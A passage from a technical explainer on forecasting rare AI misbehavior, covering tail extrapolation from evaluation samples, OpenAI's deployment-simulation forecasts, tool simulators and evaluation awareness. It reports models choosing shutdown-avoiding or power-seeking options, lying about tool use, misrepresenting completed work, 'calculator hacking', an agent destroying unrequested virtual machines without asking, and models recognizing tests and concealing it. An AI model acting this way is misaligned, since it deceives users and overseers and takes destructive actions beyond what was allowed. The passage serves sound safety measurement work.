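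The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, which amounts to assuming that −log p is log-normal. The table gives average absolute error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
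| Misuse: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Multiple-choice: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Multiple-choice: behavior frequency | 1.05 | 4.1 |

Across all sizes, 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average, even if every forecast in the 72% was off by a full factor of ten. With 900 evaluation queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

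The method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the baseline. For a safety decision, overestimating risk is better than underestimating it. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries also reduced the average error for 10,000 deployment queries from 2.2 to 1.3 orders of magnitude.

Jones and colleagues forecast aggregate risk for up to 500,000 queries, but they drew those queries with replacement from the same set of 100,000. No test extrapolated beyond about three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast for a billion queries would take a billion queries.

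A fixed sentence is a rough proxy for harmful answers in general. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and counted those containing the keyword. The forecast's average error for worst-query risk was 0.17 powers of ten, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst deployment query would be no worse than the worst evaluation query. When no evaluation query had a risk above 50% but some deployment query did, the forecast was above 50% three times out of four.

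Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentence with importance-sampling estimates of the probability of any harmful answer. They put a random 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests in an evaluation set. If a share F(τ) of requests has an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n requests exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from the evaluation set and predicted the results for the rest well. But the other 70% was only about 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, and rewordings of the same request appeared in both.

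### Multiple-choice answers as a proxy for actions

Jones and colleagues separately tested whether a system prompt could lead a model to choose a misaligned action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, along with 107 two-option questions. Each question had a misaligned option, in which the model would seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the probability that the same model picked the misaligned option.

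The errors for worst-query risk aren't comparable with the much larger errors for misuse, because many of the worst-query probabilities were large, and confusing 50% with 90% is an error of only 0.26 powers of ten. On questions where no evaluation prompt had pushed the probability above 50%, the error was 0.19, compared with 0.28 for the baseline. When the researchers combined ten questions into one score, the two methods were about equally accurate.

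These tests support the forecast of answers but provide little evidence about actions, because an agent in a real folder doesn't see two labeled options and may never consider the harmful one. Jones and colleagues give the same caveat about open-ended prompts. Gringras found that safety scores shift when the answer options are removed, which is another reason for caution.

### When the evaluation sample misses the dangerous queries

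Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Their tests met this assumption because both sets of queries came from one collection. For real deployments, they suggest drawing evaluation queries from past use or a small beta test, but they acknowledge that adversaries may adapt and that people may find new uses for a model.

Even a random sample can be too small to include the inputs most likely to cause the misbehavior. Suppose one tidying job in 5,000 has a feature that makes deletion nearly certain. The laboratory's 1,000 jobs would have an 82% chance of including no such job. In that case, the line fitted to the sampled jobs would still give a worst-case deletion probability of 21% among 100,000 jobs, but the model would delete the files almost every time in about 20 of those jobs.

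Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that this kind of underestimate also occurs on real prompts. They took 85,601 user prompts that a dataset's moderation labels marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With only 44 prompts per forecast, the method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst, the typical underestimate ranged from a factor of 5 to 246, with no consistent trend by model size. The test covered one behavior in one dataset, and its evaluation sets were smaller than any Jones and colleagues used.

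They also tested a mismatch between the two distributions in a game where a model must keep a password secret. Drawing the evaluation prompts only from the mildest kind of attack made the squared forecast error about 4.5 times as large.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning a model until its highest scores follow the line. In the password game, this reduced the squared error about 60-fold on new passwords. It also lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, so a laboratory using this method would no longer be studying the model that misbehaved. A gentler version changed the model far less and reduced the squared error about fourfold.

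### What ten points can show

The ten highest scores in a sample vary by chance. If the riskiest of the 1,000 jobs had a deletion rate of 4% instead of 2%, and the other nine in the top ten were unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 jobs would rise from 21% to 37%.

Schwarzer and Niekum calculated how large this noise is when the true tail is exactly straight. For 44 evaluation prompts and 891 deployment prompts, their figures imply a typical error equivalent to misjudging the number of deployment prompts by a factor of about 25. An error of that size would put the example's forecast anywhere from 5% to 44%.

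The forecasts are also biased. The survival estimate i/(m + 1) tends to make the top scores look more common than they are, so the fitted line usually extrapolates too high. When the deployment set is 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the average forecast matches the worst case among 4.6 times as many queries as intended. This bias may explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated, and why their overestimates grew as they extrapolated further. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove the bias but leave most of the random error.

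If the tail is curved, fitting a straight line more carefully can't fix the resulting errors. If scores approach an upper limit, the line continues past it and the forecast is too high. Schwarzer and Niekum found signs of this on several other scores for real prompts, including an automatic toxicity rating, though the size and sometimes the direction of the error changed with the sample size.

The forecast also depends on the scale. Another common way to stretch probabilities is the logit, log(p/(1 − p)). A tail that is straight on the logit scale is curved on the scale used by Jones and colleagues. Fitted to the invented data, a line on the logit scale gives a forecast of 71% for 100,000 jobs instead of 21%. Both lines fit the ten points closely, with correlations of 0.99 or better, so the points are little help in choosing between them.

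Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that small samples can easily give misleading estimates of tail shape. He scored the toxicity of model outputs and estimated a tail index, which is zero for a tail that falls off exponentially and positive for a heavier one. With 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to a model's inputs appeared to raise the index by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Every fit in the smaller experiment had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test. The estimates also depended on the scale. On raw toxicity probabilities, the four models he tested appeared to have very heavy tails, but after a logit transformation the index was close to zero or slightly negative. Zhou measured the toxicity of single outputs, not elicitation probabilities, so his results suggest caution about the method but do not directly test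 the forecasts.

*ERRORQUAKE* (2026), a study of the severity of language models' errors, avoids extrapolation. It reports expected events per million queries directly from its counts and describes its fitted tail slopes as "not a calibrated extrapolator".

### Extrapolating on a single scenario

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, point out that the scaling law may reflect differences between prompts in a dataset more than variation in one model's outputs in a given scenario. Their method extrapolates for one fixed prompt, which is closer to what a laboratory needs when it reproduces a single incident.

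They used the open model Qwen 3 4B and an altered copy that no longer refuses harmful requests. At every token, they computed both models' logits and sampled from the mixture

α × original + (1 − α) × altered.

At α = 1, the mixture is the original model. Researchers measured how often the mixture complied with a harmful request at several smaller values of α, where compliance was common enough to count. Below 50%, the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as α rose, so they extended the line to α = 1 to estimate the original model's rate.

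To test the method, Pernice and Aranguri took prompts that the original model had complied with in none of 100 runs, and tried to predict which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000. The extrapolation separated the two groups as well as ordinary sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. This shows that the method ranks prompts well, but not that its estimated rates are accurate. They also warn that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may fail elsewhere.

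To apply the method to the tidying agent, the developer would need a related model, perhaps an earlier version, that often deletes protected files, and access to the logits of both models. The researchers suggest the method could work for any outcome with a pass-or-fail check, including in multi-turn conversations, but they tested it only on single answers.

### What the forecast offers for one incident

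A forecast across many jobs lets the developer compare the job behind an incident with the others. If the engineer's folder still has a deletion rate of 0.2%, her job would rank about eleventh in risk among the 1,000 sampled, so about one job in 100 would be riskier. Fixing something peculiar to her folder would leave those jobs as dangerous as before. The developer can also use the forecast to decide whether the agent is safe enough for 100,000 jobs or needs more work first.

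The forecast can't replace runs on the engineer's folder. It doesn't estimate the rate for her folder or explain why the agent deleted her files. It gives the probable risk of the worst job in a larger set but doesn't identify that job, so the laboratory has nothing to replay. If the 1,000 jobs were variants that the laboratory wrote, the forecast would apply only to more variants of the same kind.

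Agents also make the method expensive, because the laboratory has to estimate the probability of a deletion from repeated runs and can't compute it in one pass through the model. Running each of the 1,000 jobs 1,000 times takes a million runs, or about $890,000 at the earlier price. Jones and colleagues suggest saving money by stopping early on queries that are unlikely to be among the riskiest. But a job with a 0.2% rate has about a two-in-three chance of producing no deletion in 200 runs, so stopping then would discard some of the jobs that belong in the top ten.

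With too few runs per job, noise can also make a tail appear where none exists. Suppose every job had the same true deletion rate of 0.1%. After 1,000 runs on each, the ten highest observed rates would typically be between 0.4% and 0.6%. A line through them would extend upward, even though all the jobs are equally risky. The laboratory can avoid this by measuring those ten jobs again in new runs.

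If the laboratory can read token probabilities, it can use less compute by saving each job at the point where the agent chooses its next command and reading the probability of a particular deletion command there. This misses every other command that would delete the files, just as scoring a query by one fixed sentence misses other wordings.

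## How closely laboratory rates match rates in deployment

A rate measured in the laboratory helps a developer predict a model's behavior in deployment only if the two settings are alike. Checking this requires measuring the rate in both settings with the same graders, and usually only the developer can measure it in deployment. The most direct published test appears to be the June 2026 study by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, which compared forecasts for several models with the rates observed after release.

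### Replaying real conversations with a new model

Williams and colleagues forecast misbehavior rates with a method they call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of user messages sent to the current model and keep each conversation only up to the sampled message. The new model writes the next reply, and graders with fixed prompts check it for each kind of misbehavior. The share of replies flagged for each kind is its forecast rate. After release, the same graders check a sample of the new model's real replies.

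Rerunning from a saved state, described earlier for estimating rare events, uses the same operation but starts from points chosen because they are close to a failure. Here the prefixes are a random sample of what people ask. The new model writes only one reply per prefix, so the simulation leaves out how users would respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

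The data came from about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI removed identifying information and left out users who had not allowed it to use their data. It also excluded business accounts, its coding agent Codex, and conversations with attachments, so the observed rates cover only part of real use.

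The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are kinds of misaligned behavior, such as inventing a tool's output. The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the observed rates. The April forecasts are the main ones for GPT-5.4, and they were blinded but made after the release. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

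### How far the forecasts were off

Williams and colleagues measure the error of a forecast as a factor:

error = max(forecast/observed, observed/forecast).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast of a deployment rate was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst forecasts were off by a factor of roughly 15. For example, if the observed rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 per 100,000 are both off by a factor of 1.5.

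The table gives rates for GPT-5.4 in six of the 20 categories, as hits per 100,000 replies. The last column gives the error of a naive forecast that each rate would stay the same as under GPT-5.2.

| Behavior | Rate under GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Error of simulation | Error of naive forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
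| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

Calculator hacking means that a model uses the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was 21 times too low, and the actual rate tripled when it was forecast to fall. Sampling error can't explain the miss. A forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three hits in 200,000 replies, and the 95% interval for three hits ends at about 4.4 per 100,000, well below the observed rate.

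The researchers had registered the hypothesis, H1, that the simulation would beat the naive forecast. They scored each forecast p by how improbable it made the observed count of K hits in N replies:

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]/N, where lower is better.

The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average (p = 0.66), so the data did not support H1. The score gives common behaviors the most weight, and the simulation's poor forecast for fabricated facts worsened its average score about as much as its forecast for lying about tools improved it.

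H2 was that the simulation would beat forecasts based on Challenging Prompts, a set of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already uses this set in its safety reports. It covers nine of the disallowed-content categories, and the simulation scored better in six (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected this comparison after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts registered before release gave p = 0.13.

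A median error of 1.5 is less impressive than it sounds, because most rates barely changed between models. The naive forecast's median error, calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, is also 1.5. The study's correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates, on a logarithmic scale, has the same weakness. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the naive forecast, since both reflect that some behaviors are far more common than others.

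The simulation is more useful when a rate changes. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was closer than the naive forecast in eight. But choosing categories this way guarantees that the naive forecast is off by at least that factor in each, and if the two methods were equally good, the simulation would still be closer in at least eight of the 11 about 11% of the time.

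Across all three releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 large changes in disallowed content, compared with seven for the Challenging Prompts baseline. Three of the baseline's six misses were on extremism, where it predicted no change because no model had failed any of the prompts. Excluding those three changes, the simulation was right on 9 of 10 and the baseline on 7 of 10.

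OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain no instances of the behavior 37% of the time.

### Rerunning a deployed model on its own traffic

A forecast can miss because users' conversations changed or because the simulation differs from the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by rerunning GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own deployment. If r(5.4→5.2) is the simulated rate for GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations, r(5.4→5.4) the rate on its own, and r(5.4) the rate in real use, then

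r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2)/r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4)/r(5.4)].

The first factor on the right changes only the conversations, and the second changes only the environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The two factors can also partly cancel, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the environment was faithful.

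The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the real product's, a problem they say they have since fixed. Such a difference can affect some behaviors far more than others. A model can't misuse a browser tool that is missing or always fails, while the rate of hateful replies might hardly change. Conversations probably changed little in the few months between these releases, but Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show what would happen if a new model could do much more than the old one and people began to use it differently.

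In its system card for GPT-5.6 (the safety report published with the model), OpenAI repeats the check with GPT-5.5. The median error from the environment alone was again 1.5, and several errors were too large to be noise. OpenAI says it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much since making them.

### Rates that change within one deployment

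The rate in real use changes over time. Williams and colleagues compared how much rates varied from week to week within one model's deployment with how much they changed from one model to the next. The weekly variation was larger for the median category, but the change between models was larger for the categories with the largest variation. OpenAI also updated system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the weekly changes don't come only from users.

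Some of this variation must be sampling noise. The 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations cover about seven weeks, or roughly 27,000 a week. A behavior with a rate of 5 per 100,000 would appear about once or twice a week, so its measured weekly rate could easily double or fall to zero by chance.

A confidence interval from one week's runs may not cover the rate a month later, however many runs the laboratory made. The researchers drew prefixes from a long period to get broad coverage. They now think the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts.

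### Simulating the tools of a coding agent

Chat replies are easier to replay than agent runs, which may include hundreds of tool calls. The files and websites those calls used may have changed since, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model, the tool simulator, write what each tool call would have returned. They tested this on about 120,000 coding runs by OpenAI employees.

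The simulator had four aids:

- the original run, so that a repeated command can return the same result, including a temporary failure;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in an isolated container where commands can actually run;
- a database of past tool calls and their results;
- read-only access to network services.

To measure realism, the researchers showed a judge model the same prefix with one real and one simulated continuation and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-5.4 was both simulator and judge, so the 49.5% may partly reflect differences that GPT-5.4 fails to notice. When OpenAI later used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge for its GPT-5.6 tests, the judge picked the simulated run as real 42% of the time.

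Comparing misbehavior rates gives more direct evidence. GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in simulated and real employee use. The simulation predicted more serious misbehavior from GPT-5.6 Sol than from GPT-5.5, such as deleting cloud data without asking, and OpenAI reports an increase of similar size in its employees' real use. The Transformer news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts the highest rate in OpenAI's chart at about 0.25% of coding tasks. In one real case, a user authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines. The model couldn't find them and instead ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking, possibly destroying unsaved work.

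OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation on more than 54,000 employee tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. Running both models on the same prefixes removes errors that affect them equally, so the ratio of their flag rates should be more reliable than either rate alone. OpenAI cautions that the result is a signal about use inside the company and does not directly measure how customers' agents will behave.

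### Public conversations in place of private logs

Outside researchers don't have a developer's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to older OpenAI models. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time.

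Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to its rate in deployment, although the original chats came from models that had never shown it. The errors were about 37 times larger for six categories related to agents' work, such as lying about tools, than for the other categories. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting, so the developer of a tidying agent would learn very little from such data.

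Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read to judge misaligned behavior. In the main study, hiding that reasoning raised the average error in the misalignment categories from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In Sheahan and Carroll's larger comparison, hiding it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

### When the model recognizes a test

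Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes that it is in a test. If the model then behaves differently, the laboratory's rate is biased. Let a_L be the share of laboratory runs that the model takes for tests and a_U the same share in real use. Let p_t be the misbehavior rate when the model thinks it is in a test and p_n the rate when it doesn't. The laboratory measures a_L × p_t + (1 − a_L) × p_n, the field rate has a_U in place of a_L, and the difference is

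laboratory rate − field rate = (a_L − a_U) × (p_t − p_n).

More laboratory runs narrow the confidence interval around the laboratory rate but don't bring that rate closer to the deployment rate. Suppose an agent that tidies files deletes protected ones in 0.2% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 99% of laboratory runs and 5% of deployment runs, it deletes protected files in 0.002% of laboratory runs and 0.19% of deployment runs. A million laboratory runs would produce about 20 deletions, with a 95% interval of 0.0013% to 0.0031%, far below the deployment rate.

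The bias disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in both settings. Williams and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.2 did so in three ways. First, a separate copy of the model read each finished run and classified it as a test or real use. Second, a monitor looked for places in the model's reasoning where it explicitly stated that its alignment was being tested. Third, a monitor looked for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded or overseen.

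| Measure | Real use | Simulated deployment | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning states that it is an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.8% to 29.1% |

Simulated conversations were much closer to real use than any traditional test was. Models were slightly less likely to suspect a test in simulated conversations than in real ones. A reply in an online discussion of Williams and colleagues' work suggested that failed tool calls and other surprises make models suspect a test, and that the simulation without simulated tools presumably contained fewer of them.

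The three measures imply very different biases. The first shows what the model can work out when asked, which may be much more than it considers while working. If the tidying agent suspected a test in 26.8% of laboratory runs, the rate at which GPT-5.2 said it suspected one in the scheming tests, its measured deletion rate would be about 0.15%, roughly a quarter too low. OpenAI notes that a model may instead be careless because it believes it is in a toy environment, which would make the laboratory rate too high.

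A model may also recognize a test without mentioning it, and the last two measures would then miss this. Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being tested much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that the independent evaluator Apollo Research concluded that this weakened its tests of Astra. OpenAI also found Astra better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so a low count of such mentions is weaker evidence that Astra did not recognize a test than it would be for earlier models.

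### What outsiders can check

Employees of OpenAI designed the simulation, ran it on OpenAI's models, and graded the results with another OpenAI model. They published the failure of H1, the corrections that weakened their case, and the full table of forecasts. But the real-use rates come from private conversations, so nobody outside the company can recount them. A comparable test by another developer on its own traffic would show whether the errors are typical.

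The choice of grader matters because the study used the same one for the forecast and the observed rate. The study therefore measures how well two graded rates agree, and false positives common to both make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the true rates are 1 per 100,000 in simulation and 10 in use, and the grader wrongly flags another 10 per 100,000 in both. The graded rates are then 11 and 20, so the forecast appears to be off by a factor of 1.8 when it is actually off by a factor of 10.

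Sheahan and Carroll also had an OpenAI model judge replies by 15 models from four developers. They acknowledge that the judge might favor other OpenAI models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was an OpenAI model too.

### Forecasting the deletion rate of a new version

The developer of the tidying agent could use the same method to forecast the deletion rate of a new version. The laboratory would draw recent jobs at random from the product's logs, restore each folder as it was, and let the new version carry out the user's request. The scenarios would then appear in their real proportions, so the laboratory would no longer need the shares of real use in the first section's table. The restored folders would also look like real work, while a hand-made folder with five files and a subfolder named "records" may look like a test.

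This agent is easier to simulate than most because its file commands can run on a copy of the folder. But the laboratory also has to run the agent's real software, including the part that shortens long conversations.

Before trusting a forecast, the laboratory should rerun the current version on its own past jobs. Suppose the logs contain 100 wrongful deletions in 100,000 jobs, and the rerun produces only 50. The simulation misses half the deletions. If the new version then produces 20 on the same jobs, a corrected forecast is

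20 × 100/50 = 40 deletions per 100,000 jobs.

The errors in the three counts combine to give a relative standard error of √(1/20 + 1/50 + 1/100), or 28%. The 95% range is therefore roughly 23 to 70 per 100,000. The two sets of reruns would cost about $178,000 at the earlier price of $0.89 per run.

The correction assumes that the simulation misses the same share of deletions for both versions. Williams and colleagues published the old model's simulated rate for nine categories, which allows a rough check. The correction would have lowered the median error of their GPT-5.4 forecasts from 1.5 to about 1.25, but it would have made about as many forecasts worse as better. The forecast could still have an error like the one for calculator hacking if the new version deletes files in a different way, such as through a tool that the simulation handles badly.

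If the true field rate were one in 50,000, as in the earlier example of selective reporting, the 100,000 logged jobs would contain about two deletions, too few to check or correct the simulation. The developer could still compare the two versions on prefixes where a protected file is already on the list for deletion, but this would not provide a field rate.
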